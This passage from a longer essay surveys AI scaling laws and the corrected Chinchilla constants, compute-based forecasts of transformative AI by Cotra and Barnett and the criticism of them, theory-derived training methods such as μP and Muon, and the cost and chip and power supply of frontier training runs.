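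Chinchilla was also cheaper to use because, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, it needed roughly a quarter as much compute for each answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that about 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss at a fixed training budget, and that many developers now train small models well past that ratio because they are cheap to run.

DeepMind attributed its disagreement with OpenAI to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower the rate during a run, and the final loss is best if the rate reaches its minimum just as training ends. OpenAI used one schedule for every model, so its short runs stopped while the steps were still large and gave worse results than they should have. But when Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced both rules in 2024, they found that other details mattered more,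 including how OpenAI had counted the compute in a network's last layer. By then, developers had been using DeepMind's better rule for two years without an established explanation of why OpenAI's was wrong.

### A correction to the constants

The published Chinchilla constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did not have DeepMind's data, so for *Chinchilla Scaling* they recovered 240 of the training runs from a graph in DeepMind's paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The published formula fitted these points badly, and its margins of error were so narrow that DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 training runs to justify them.

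DeepMind's researchers confirmed that the main cause was their fitting program, which had averaged the errors instead of summing them. The smaller values made it stop too early. The researchers had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. They give losses of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, which halves the predicted gap between the two models.

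The correction makes the formula consistent with the rest of DeepMind's work. When a compute budget is split optimally, 1% more parameters should help as much as 1% more tokens, which means that α × A/N^α should equal β × B/D^β. For Chinchilla, the published constants give 0.028 and 0.046, which implies that the model should have been even smaller and trained on more text. The corrected constants give nearly equal values, 0.0283 and 0.0275.

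The two versions disagree more when extrapolated further from the data. With the published constants, even an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's 1.937. With the corrected constants, a model of about 2.2 trillion parameters trained on that many tokens would match Chinchilla's loss. Epoch AI lists several later works that relied on the faulty fit, including a study of how to balance training and serving costs and a popular essay on running out of training text.

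The Chinchilla rule came from measurement, without a theory. By the corrected formula, a developer who divided compute well between model size and training data could have matched Gopher with about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, half of what DeepMind used. If affordable compute grows fourfold a year, the rule saved six months.

### What a scaling law leaves out

Scaling laws are useful to developers mainly because they predict a model's loss from its training budget before most of the money is spent. Shortly after starting to train GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Such predictions make it much easier to approve a very expensive training run.

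The laws don't explain why the loss falls as it does. The OpenAI team compared them to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without tracking its molecules, and hoped that somebody would find the underlying theory. Several researchers have since tried to derive the laws. Hoffmann and colleagues used some theory to choose the form of their equation, which divides the error into a part from limited model size and a part from limited training. But the theory they cited covers much simpler networks and suggested exponents of about one half, while the measured ones were 0.34 for size and 0.28 for training. Halving the size term takes nearly eight times the parameters with an exponent of 0.34, compared with four times for an exponent of one half.

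Forecasters also have to relate loss to the abilities that customers pay for. The OpenAI team warned that a smooth fall in loss could hide sudden changes in what models can do, much as steady economic growth doesn't show which inventions caused it. To predict from a budget when models will gain an important ability, a forecaster has to estimate how much compute or how low a loss that ability requires. The two best-known forecasts of the period based this estimate on different sources.

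### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds work on AI safety. In 2020 the foundation asked her when human-level AI would arrive, as Scott Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors*. Her draft report dealt with "transformative AI", software with as much impact as the industrial revolution. In a 2021 interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defines that impact more precisely as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth, so that the economy doubles about every two and a half years instead of every 25.

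Her method is Moravec's with training added. He had asked when people could afford to run a brain's worth of computing, and she asked when they could afford to train a model that makes a transformative difference. The calculation has four inputs:

- the FLOP needed to train such a model with the methods of 2020
- how much developers will spend on a single training run
- how much compute a dollar buys
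- how quickly better methods reduce the requirement.

The first is by far the hardest, and Cotra used several biological comparisons ("anchors") to estimate a range for it. The low end is the computation in one human upbringing. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, thirty years of experience comes to about 10^24 FLOP. The high end is all the computation done by our ancestors' nervous systems since neurons evolved, about 10^41 FLOP. Engineers should not need more than that, because evolution produced human intelligence by blind search.

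Cotra put most of her weight in between, on an artificial network about as powerful as a brain. She estimated its training data from OpenAI's 2020 measurements, inferring that data should grow as N^0.8. Her median estimate was 22 trillion data points, according to a commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), her later review of the forecast. The training compute then depends on how long the model must work before anyone can tell whether it did well. As a rough illustration, at 10^15 FLOP per second, 22 trillion examples take 2 × 10^28 FLOP if each lasts one second and 2 × 10^33 if each lasts a day.

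The other three inputs turn the requirement into a date. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) describes the gap as about twelve orders of magnitude and says Cotra expected growth of 3.6-fold a year from spending, cheaper hardware and better methods combined. At that constant rate, the gap would close 21.6 years after 2020, in the early 2040s. Cotra's median was later, around 2050, partly because spending growth in her model slows as spending approaches a fixed share of the economy.

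As in Moravec's forecast, a large error in the compute requirement changes the predicted date only a little. If the model needs ten times more compute than estimated, the wait grows by less than two years. An error in the growth rate is more serious because it applies to every year.

### Barnett's framework

The compute-based framework in Matthew Barnett's 2023 essay for Epoch AI keeps the structure of Cotra's forecast but estimates the compute required from a scaling law instead of from the human brain. Barnett starts from the idea that if nobody can tell a model's mathematics papers from those of human mathematicians, the model must be at least as competent as they are. The forecast then depends on how low the model's loss has to be before nobody can tell the papers apart.

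L − E, the gap between a model's loss and that of a perfect predictor, measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge that a machine wrote the text. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's gap is 0.157. Odds of 100 to 1 require evidence of ln 100 = 4.6, so the judge would need about 4.6 ÷ 0.157 = 29 tokens, or a couple of sentences. For the judge to need 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a scientific paper, the gap would have to be 0.00046, about 340 times smaller. By the same formula, training such a model would take about 10^38 FLOP.

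Real judges are much less perceptive than an ideal one. If a person extracts a tenth as much evidence from each token, the figure falls by a factor of several hundred thousand, to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, so the method depends heavily on a guess about human judges. Barnett allowed for this and for the possibility that scientific writing is harder to learn than ordinary web text. He thought that fewer than 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough with 2022 methods, and treated this as an upper limit because an AI could transform the economy without imitating people. His own estimate of the compute required centred on 10^32 FLOP, give or take a factor of about a thousand.

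He then added trends in spending, hardware prices and algorithms, and allowed for regulation and other delays. He estimated a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043, with a median arrival year of 2045. His main criterion for transformative AI was world output growing by more than 30% in a year.

Barnett put the chance of this within four years at only about 1%, because he expected deployment to be slow. He argued that even if somebody had discovered the necessary software in 2023, and it was as efficient as a brain, the supply of chips would have delayed the economic effects by years. He estimated from Nvidia's sales that all the AI chips in the world could perform at most 10^22 FLOP per second. At 10^15 per worker, they could run about 10 million human-equivalent workers, compared with a human labour force of about 3 billion. A new chip factory takes about three years to build.

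### Whether algorithms follow hardware

An obvious weakness of Barnett's claim that compute matters most is that algorithms have also improved very quickly. His reply depends on which of his three sources produced most of the improvements: theoretical insight, ideas that have to wait for faster hardware, or experiment.

Backpropagation comes closest to pure theoretical insight, while convolutional networks needed the hardware and data of 2012 to beat other methods at recognising photographs. If most improvements came from scale or experiment, cheaper compute would have driven the progress in algorithms too.

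He turned to fields with longer records for evidence. Katja Grace (2013) studied six areas, including chess, factoring large numbers and testing logical formulas, and found that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much to progress as better hardware. Thorsten Koch and colleagues (2022) ran old and new programs for mathematical optimisation, which airlines and factories use for scheduling. Over about twenty years, hardware became about 20 times faster, while algorithms improved about 9-fold for problems where the answers can be fractions and about 50-fold where some must be whole numbers.

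In 2013, the economist Robin Hanson had interpreted the match in Grace's results as a sign that hardware was driving both, and Barnett tentatively agreed.

It's hard to say that algorithms and hardware improved at the same rate, because two estimates of algorithmic progress on the same kind of problem differ by a factor of three. Koch's 50-fold gain means the time to solve a problem halved every three and a half years. Cotra's report quotes another estimate for whole-number problems, in which the time halved every 13 months between 1996 and 2017 on the same hardware.

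The result also depends on the level of performance that the researcher picks. To win the 1995 computer chess championship, modern software would have needed about 50 times less compute than the winner used, but hardware contributed far more, since modern machines would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold. Software contributed far more to reaching the standard of 2015, because no affordable amount of hardware would bring the 1995 program up to that level. Koch and colleagues similarly found that their old programs could not solve many of today's problems in any reasonable time.

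Hanson's reading is plausible and fits the history of neural networks well, but the equal rates are weak evidence for it. A direct test would measure whether recent improvements help at small scale. Researchers did this for language models in 2025.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized the biological anchors in December 2021. He argued that the compute needed for human-level AI depends on the algorithm, which nobody had. In his view, a brain and a computer program may use computation in completely different ways, so knowing how much the brain uses is almost no help in estimating how much the program needs. He compared the method to noting that a brain runs on about 20 watts and then forecasting human-level AI for the year in which computers first had 20 watts of power.

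McCarthy had made the same complaint against Moravec, but he thought missing ideas could delay AI for centuries. Yudkowsky expected researchers to find new methods that needed much less compute, so he thought Cotra's date was too late.

Cotra's defenders can reply that her model allows for better methods, since the compute requirement falls each year. Her range also covered seventeen orders of magnitude, so she was not claiming to know the algorithm. Yudkowsky answered this kind of reply by arguing that a steady trend describes improvements to existing methods, and that a new kind of method would not follow it.

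The Chinchilla result supports him, because it lengthened Cotra's forecast even though it showed developers how to get a lower loss from the same compute. She had fixed the size of the network by comparison with the brain, and the new rule required more data for a network of a given size. For a model 1,000 times larger than GPT-3, her N^0.8 rule multiplies GPT-3's data by 250, and the Chinchilla rule multiplies it by 1,000. The change raised her compute requirement about fourfold and made her forecast date a year later. Some readers of the 2022 update objected that a discovery that saves compute should not lengthen a forecast. They were right, because it should do so only if advanced AI really requires a network sized by comparison with the brain, and there was little reason to think it does.

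Cotra's general approach has held up better since then. Alexander argues that no new paradigm had appeared by February 2026, that progress still came largely from compute, and that "effective compute" was still a useful measure of it. He accepts that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date than Cotra did. Yudkowsky had argued that either deep learning would succeed quickly or somebody would find something better, and so far deep learning has succeeded.

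*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that this gives Cotra too much credit, because estimating the required compute was the hard part and she got it badly wrong. It is too early to say how wrong, since nobody has yet trained a model that is transformative in her sense. But forecasters who admire her framework have tended to use its trends without the biological anchors, which suggests that Yudkowsky was right about the anchors, even though his new paradigm has not been needed.

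### Forecasting without a theory

*AI timelines and theoretical understanding of deep learning*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objects that people believe in advanced AI this century largely because experts do, but that these experts can't explain why their own systems work. They choose designs by trial and error, helped by rules of thumb, and have no theory of deep learning as precise as the physics of electrons. Their forecasts may therefore rest on the same impression of rapid progress that anyone can get from the news.

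One reply in the discussion points out that experts with a theory have also forecast badly, though they should deserve more trust if a lack of theory is a reason to distrust experts. Fifty years earlier, researchers in symbolic AI wrote their programs' rules by hand and understood them thoroughly, but their forecasts were terrible. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

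The example shows that understanding a program is not enough to forecast its successors. It doesn't show that understanding is useless, because Simon lacked a theory of intelligence, which he could have used to judge how much his programs were missing.

Another commenter pointed out that if nobody understands deep learning well enough to predict that it will soon reach general intelligence, nobody can rule that out either. Sceptics who believe that deep learning lacks some essential ingredient would need the same missing theory to justify their belief. Ignorance should therefore widen a forecast, putting more probability on both early and late dates, rather than simply make it later. McCarthy allowed for both when he said "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years."

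Cotra and Barnett were less exposed to the objection than people who rely on surveys, because they extrapolated measured trends. Such trends can support predictions without a theory, as tide tables did for sailors before Newton. But without a theory, forecasters can't tell when a trend will stop, and the rule for splitting a budget between model size and data lasted only two years. Their forecasts therefore needed wide margins of error, and Cotra's were too narrow. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, made this criticism early on, noting that she had used single values instead of ranges for quantities such as the growth of algorithmic efficiency.

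### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Cotra was the first to revise her forecast. In 2022 she moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. She had decided that automating AI research would be enough to speed up everything else, so AI would not need to do all of science to be transformative. She also thought that training on short tasks might be enough to produce such AI, and progress had been faster than she expected.

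Cotra's largest error was her estimate of how fast methods improve. She had written that she spent less time on this than on any other part of the model. She relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or by half every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't tune their methods directly for a goal that nobody has reached. Alexander, using figures from Epoch AI, puts the actual gain for leading models at threefold a year, compared with the 1.3-fold she had expected. He explains that matching AlexNet was an easy target with few savings left to find, while the most advanced models still had a lot of room for improvement.

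She came much closer on money and chips. Applying Alexander's figures to the same gap of twelve orders of magnitude shows how much each error mattered:

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's figures | 3.6-fold | 21.6 |
| With actual growth in compute | 4.7-fold | 17.9 |
| With actual gains in efficiency | 8.3-fold | 13.1 |
| With both | 10.7-fold | 11.7 |

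Correcting the efficiency estimate alone removes more than eight of the ten years of error. The best-known forecast based on the price of compute was nearly right about hardware and spending, and was off by a decade mainly because of efficiency. This gives the theoretical view little support, because the gains missing from the forecast came from better data and methods, and few of them depended on a theory of learning.

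Cotra has kept revising in the same direction. By 2026 she had moved to METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and rates tasks by how long they would take a human expert. That January she published forecasts for the year, and in February she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her software engineering forecasts already looked much too conservative.

Barnett's forecast is harder to judge. Soon after publication, critics persuaded him that he had given too little probability to dates before 2030, and he raised it to 18%. His argument against very short timelines has held up so far. AI has advanced a great deal, but with five months of his four years left, world output is growing far less than 30% a year.

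Newer forecasts base the compute requirement on measurements of what models can do instead of on the brain. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. It estimates the effective compute needed for this from METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI systems can complete. This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, since the requirement is now based on existing programs. The forecaster still has to guess how long a task an AI must be able to complete before a company would make that choice.

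## 2022 to 2026: what the theory of learning has given to practice

A developer can use a scaling law to decide how large a model to train, but not how to set up the training run. Theory's main contributions to that setup are a rule for copying settings from small models to large ones and a family of optimizers that grew out of mathematical work. Its overall influence is still small. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), who are optimistic about theory in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, concede that it "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning".

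### Why the best learning rate depends on width

Before a training run starts, the developer has to choose the learning rate, the size of the random initial weights and several other settings. A learning rate that is too low wastes compute, and one that is too high makes the loss shoot up and the run fail. Developers can try a hundred combinations on a small model, but nobody can afford that many trial runs of the largest models, so developers guessed those settings from smaller ones.

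These guesses often failed because the best learning rate depends on a network's width, the number of units in each layer. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best rate for image classifiers changed roughly tenfold between widths 256 and 8,192. The narrowest network's best rate gave very bad results in the widest one.

They explain the problem with a tiny network that has one input, n hidden units and one output. If the input is 1, the output is v₁u₁ + … + vₙuₙ, where the u weights lead into the hidden units and the v weights lead out. Usually, the u weights start at a typical size of 1 and the v weights at 1/√n. The products have random signs and mostly cancel, so the output also starts at a typical size of about 1, whatever the width.

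A training step with learning rate η then adds ηθuᵢ to each vᵢ, where θ depends on the error but not on the width. This adds ηθ(u₁² + … + uₙ²) to the output. Squares are never negative, so the terms don't cancel, and the total is about ηθn. With the same η and θ, a step therefore moves the output about 32 times as far at width 8,192 as at width 256.

Dividing the learning rate by n would steady the output, but it would also nearly stop the u weights from learning. Each step adds ηθv to a u weight, which is roughly a millionth of the weight's size at width 8,192, with η = 1/n and θ about 1. Similarly, the word embeddings in wide transformers (the lists of numbers that represent words) hardly change at a learning rate low enough to keep the output stable.

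### The maximal update parameterization

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, had already found a solution by working out what happens as the width goes to infinity. They proved that when the initial weights and learning rates vary as powers of the width, any setup that is stable and learns anything has one of two limits. Either the hidden units adapt to the data, or they stay almost as they were at the random start and the network learns only by combining them differently. The usual setup leads to the second limit. Yang and Hu proposed an alternative, the maximal update parameterization (μP), which lets every layer change as much as it can without making the output blow up.

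In the tiny network, μP starts the v weights at 1/n, lowers their learning rate to η/n and raises the rate for the u weights to ηn. The change in v then adds (ηθ/n) × n = ηθ to the output. The change in u adds ηθn × (v₁² + … + vₙ²) = ηθn × 1/n = ηθ. Both layers now learn, and neither contribution depends on the width.

The rules differ for a transformer trained with Adam, the usual optimizer, because Adam already rescales each step. For a model 16 times wider, the developer divides the learning rate by 16 in the hidden and output layers and leaves it unchanged for the embeddings. The output weights start 16 times smaller, instead of the usual 4. With one more change, to how attention scores are scaled, the developer can tune a narrow model and copy its settings to a wide one.

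### What copying the settings saved

Yang, Hu and colleagues tested this on BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters. They tried 256 combinations of settings on a model with 13 million parameters, training each for a tenth of the usual number of steps. Each trial used about 1/220 of the compute needed to train BERT-large, so the whole search used about as much as one full run. BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683 with the settings they found, compared with 1.731 with settings that Nvidia had already tuned. When they copied settings without μP, training diverged.

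They then applied the method to the version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, tuning the hyperparameters on a model 168 times smaller. Tuning took 7% as much compute as the full training run. The resulting model performed about as well as the published version with 13 billion parameters. If μP was responsible for the whole gain, it halved the compute needed for that level of performance and was worth about six months, as much as the Chinchilla rule.

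That probably gives μP too much credit. The team retrained the original model for comparison but mistakenly gave it a different method of marking word positions, and the μP model used more precise arithmetic. GPT-3's original settings were also poor. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports that tuning only the learning rate in the GPT-3 recipe for a 100-million-parameter model made training up to twice as fast. Careful tuning by any method might therefore have produced much of the gain.

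Developers can also choose settings without theory by finding the best ones at several small model sizes, fitting a power law and extrapolating it. Wen and colleagues describe this as common practice for large models. Compared with this method, μP mainly saves some small runs and removes some of the guesswork.

The theory also doesn't fully explain why the method works, so even the best example of theory helping practice relies partly on know-how. The small model must be wide enough that its best settings have stopped changing, but narrow enough that extra width would still lower the loss, or there would be no reason to train the large one. Experiments show that such widths exist, but Yang, Hu and colleagues called the reason a theoretical puzzle. Their theory covers only width, so they relied on experiments to show that settings carry over to deeper models, larger batches and longer runs.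 Settings that control overfitting generally don't carry over.

### Shampoo and Muon

AdamW, a modified form of Adam, was the standard optimizer for language models for nearly a decade. It adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Shampoo, which Google researchers published in 2018, instead uses the fact that a layer's weights form a matrix.

When a layer's weights form a matrix, the gradient G, which gives the change in weights that lowers the loss fastest, is also a matrix. It factors as G = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain independent directions of change and Σ contains their strengths. The Shampoo optimizer multiplies G on the left by (GGᵀ)^(−1/4) and on the right by (GᵀG)^(−1/4), using running averages of both products. Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse showed in 2024 that without the averaging, each multiplication removes a factor of Σ^(1/2), leaving only UVᵀ. If a gradient has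 strength 100 in one direction and 1 in another, plain gradient descent moves 100 times further in the first, while a step along UVᵀ moves equally far in both.

Keller Jordan's Muon, from the same year, approximates UVᵀ directly with a few matrix multiplications, which avoids most of Shampoo's overhead. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that the resulting update is also steepest descent in the "spectral norm". To a first approximation, it lowers the loss fastest among all steps that limit how much the layer's output can change for an input of a given size.

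Researchers disagree about how much compute Muon and other alternatives to AdamW save. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported in 2025 that Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with half the compute. Wen and colleagues tuned eleven optimizers much more thoroughly and found that the best ones were 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as efficient at 1.2 billion. They think many of the reported twofold gains came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW.

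Qiu and colleagues suspected that the gain shrank because researchers had scaled the settings wrongly. They extended μP to Shampoo, Muon and the related optimizer SOAP, and the gain stayed near 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, whereas with the usual setup it quickly vanished as models grew. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) also reports that μP transferred Muon's settings cleanly to a 3.7-billion-parameter model.

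However, theory may not be essential here either. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) set Muon's learning rate by matching the typical size of its updates to AdamW's, a shortcut that Qiu and colleagues consider incorrect. Muon still reached a lower loss than AdamW on Nvidia models with up to 72 billion parameters. The benefit to users was less clear, since the largest model's average coding score rose from 59.0 to 63.5 but its average mathematics score fell from 84.0 to 80.8.

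Muon may shorten training more through batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. On the largest model, Khona and colleagues doubled Muon's batch from 25 million to 50 million tokens and still got a lower loss than with AdamW at 25 million. A run on a trillion tokens then takes about 20,000 updates instead of 40,000. Updates have to happen one after another, so a developer with twice as many chips could finish in roughly half the time.

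Moonshot used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model released in July 2025. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as models trained with Muon. Shampoo was already seven years old when Kimi K2 was released, and engineering accounts for much of the delay. A developer can split AdamW's work among chips in any way, but these optimizers need whole matrices. SOAP made training diverge on an 8-billion-parameter model until Khona and colleagues changed it to use the newest gradient at every step. Moonshot had to cap attention scores, which grew out of control under Muon.

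The form of Muon's update came from mathematics, but mathematics has not fully explained why the update works so well. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) derives that Muon reduces loss faster than plain gradient descent on a simplified memory task, and confirms this on a language model with 100 million parameters. However, developers of language models rarely use plain gradient descent. Simon and colleagues list what makes a good optimizer among their open problems.

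### Attempts to derive the scaling laws

Scaling-law exponents are a demanding test for a theory because anyone can compare the predicted number with a measured one. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict how fast the loss falls with more text when neither model size nor compute is the limit. Their argument has four steps:

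1. In a text of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations between tokens of about 1/√P.
2. Real correlations between tokens n places apart weaken as n^(−β). A model can learn from them only where they exceed the chance level, so the distance it can use grows as P^(1/(2β)).
3. Knowing the previous n tokens reduces the uncertainty about the next one, which approaches its minimum as n^(−γ).
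4. The excess loss, meaning the part above that minimum, therefore falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT models, the measured values are γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which give an exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the exponent is 0.141. Ten times as much text should therefore cut the excess loss by 35% for the stories and 28% for Wikipedia. Small transformers trained on these texts matched the predictions within the margins of error over most of the range tested.

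This result is impressive because nobody adjusted the theory to fit the learning curves. But the models could use only a few tens of previous tokens, while commercial models handle more than 100,000. Cagnetta and colleagues also estimated γ from the losses of models they had already trained on the text, so a developer still has to train a model to get the prediction.

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) offer a rival theory in which the exponents barely depend on the text. They attribute the fall in loss to softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. As the probabilities approach certainty, the gradients shrink, and the loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of training steps. They also argue that the error from limited width is proportional to 1/width and the error from limited depth to 1/depth. The number of parameters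 grows as width² × depth, so increasing width and depth in proportion gives an exponent of 1/3 for model size.

The corrected Chinchilla exponents, 0.35 for size and 0.37 for data, are close to 1/3, and Liu and Gore also fit several other model families. But 1/3 is far from Cagnetta and colleagues' 0.185 and 0.141. The theories may apply to different situations, because Cagnetta and colleagues trained until text was the only limit, while Liu and Gore describe a single pass through the data, where more text also means more steps. A forecaster would still have to know which theory applies to a new model. Liu and Gore present theirs as a hypothesis that needs more testing.

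More rigorous work is further from practice. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review, notes that none of the rigorous analyses of scaling laws covers transformers or attention. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives exact laws for a model that predicts each token from only the previous one, and describes first-principles explanations as limited even in simple settings. Simon and colleagues likewise conclude that no framework can yet reliably predict scaling exponents in advance across realistic settings.

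Developers lose little by this, because they can measure the exponents with small runs. A theory that showed how to improve the exponents would help them much more. Liu and Gore calculate that the excess loss is inversely proportional to the sixth root of compute when a developer splits the compute budget well, so halving the loss takes 64 times the compute. If the exponent were 1/5 instead of 1/6, it would take 32 times.

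### "Learning mechanics" and its critics

Simon and colleagues published their paper in April 2026 and revised it in November. They think a theory of deep learning is emerging that will resemble physics, and they call it "learning mechanics". It would predict averages over a whole network, such as its loss, rather than the value of each weight. They present five lines of evidence:

- **Solvable cases.** Mathematicians can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly. Networks without nonlinear functions, for example, learn the strongest patterns in the data first.
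- **Informative limits.** Very large networks become simpler to analyse, as in Yang and Hu's work on infinite width.
- **Simple empirical laws.** Besides scaling laws, researchers have found that the curvature of the loss tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, steeper curvature would make each step overshoot by more than the last.
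- **Theories of settings.** μP separates the choice of learning rate from the choice of width.
- **Universal behaviour.** Image generators with different designs produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

There is good evidence that some theory of learning is possible, but weaker evidence that it will be useful. Simon and colleagues count scaling laws among theory's practical successes, although these came from measurement. Of the remaining successes, μP and the optimizers matter most for training.

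Simon and colleagues also reply to sceptics who say that decades of work should have produced a theory by now. They answer that successful networks are recent, that experiments on them are cheap and that other sciences took decades too. They agree that language models are too complex to explain from first principles soon, but expect theories of individual parts to help in the meantime. To the objection that AI systems might work out the theory before people do, they reply that they think humans will still be involved, and that people need a theory they can understand in order to oversee AI. This last reply depends on a guess about how people and machines will divide the research.

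Critics think the programme has mostly explained what experimenters already knew. They say that engineers who train large language models rarely find academic theory useful, and that someone could have found μP by experiment or from a toy model. Yang and Hu derived the scaling rules from the infinite-width analysis, after developers had spent years guessing. The rules look easy in the tiny network above, but that is weak evidence that someone would soon have found them another way.

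Another criticism is that theorists have studied learning when they should have studied data. The random-label experiment had already suggested in 2016 that the data were important, yet there is still no good theory of data. Anyone can guess that training on Python code will help a model write Ruby more than it will help it design a jet engine, but no theory can calculate this from the texts. Simon and colleagues reply that the field needs theories of both data and learning, which seems right, since different networks learn different things from the same data. But the gap still matters for the pace of AI, because developers have probably made their largest gains through data, where theorists have the least to offer.

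### Whether any release waited for theory

No release date is known to have depended on these results. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, two years before anyone showed how μP could improve its settings. It is more plausible that GPT-4 depended on them, because Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers helped write *Tensor Programs V*. However, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's training method, so outsiders can't tell whether it used μP. Even if it did, fitting a power law to small runs would probably have worked well enough instead.

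Kimi K2's training run gives a rough estimate of how much time Muon saves. The model uses 32 billion parameters for each token and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If Moonshot had 2,000 chips, each delivering 3.3 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, the run would have taken 52 days. With AdamW it would have taken 5 days longer by Wen and colleagues' lowest estimate of Muon's advantage, 21 days longer by Qiu and colleagues' estimate, and 52 days longer by Moonshot's own. A developer could avoid the delay by renting more chips. So far, theory has mainly helped developers get more from their compute, and they could have bought most of the same progress with a somewhat larger budget.

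## 2022 to 2026: the cost of training and the supply of chips and power

If a somewhat larger budget can achieve as much as most recent theory, the pace of AI depends heavily on how fast budgets grow and how soon developers can turn money into working chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. It also reports that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023, which explains the difference, since 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.

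### What a training run costs

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of the largest training runs up to the end of 2023. Each estimate adds the cost of electricity to the value the hardware lost during the run, assuming that hardware loses about 28% of its value a year as better chips appear. By this measure GPT-4 cost $40 million, more than any other publicly announced model. Buying the hardware cost about $800 million. A developer needs the whole cluster even for a three-month run, so unless it can rent the machines from a cloud company, the purchase price is the better guide to whether it could train such a model.

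The estimates for four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, also cover staff, experiments and failed runs. Computing hardware made up 47 to 64% of the total cost, research staff 29 to 49%, and energy 2 to 6%. Developers therefore spent from about half as much to about the same amount on the people who find and apply the methods as on hardware. Excluding equity, the staff share falls to 19 to 33%.

The cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a run would cost a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Public estimates have risen more slowly. *The price of the frontier*, Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, shows that the most expensive known run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. It would have cost about 18 times as much if costs had grown 2.4-fold a year, and about 65 times as much if they had grown 3.5-fold.

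Secrecy probably accounts for part of the shortfall, because outsiders can't estimate the cost of a run whose details the developer withholds. But some of the shortfall may be real. The largest run known to Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic says it used less than a fifth of that for most of its 2026 models. Fivefold growth fits the years 2020 to 2025 well, but it is less certain that it fits 2026.

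### Turning money into working chips

A developer that can afford to train a model also needs a supply of chips. An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply the model's parameters fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. Advanced packaging mounts the two side by side on a base with very dense wiring. Only a few companies can make the processors, make the memory or do the packaging, so a shortage of any one limits the number of finished chips, whatever buyers offer to pay. The chips then need a building with cooling and a power supply.

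Energy makes up only 2 to 6% of a model's cost, so even doubling its price would add little, but supplying enough power takes time. The largest data centres now draw close to a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site takes about two years to build. Bengio and colleagues consider an energy bottleneck one plausible reason for AI progress to slow by 2030.

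Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how the lead time, from planning a project to having its product in use, grows with the size of the investment:

| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
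| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

They argued that these lead times will slow the growth of compute:

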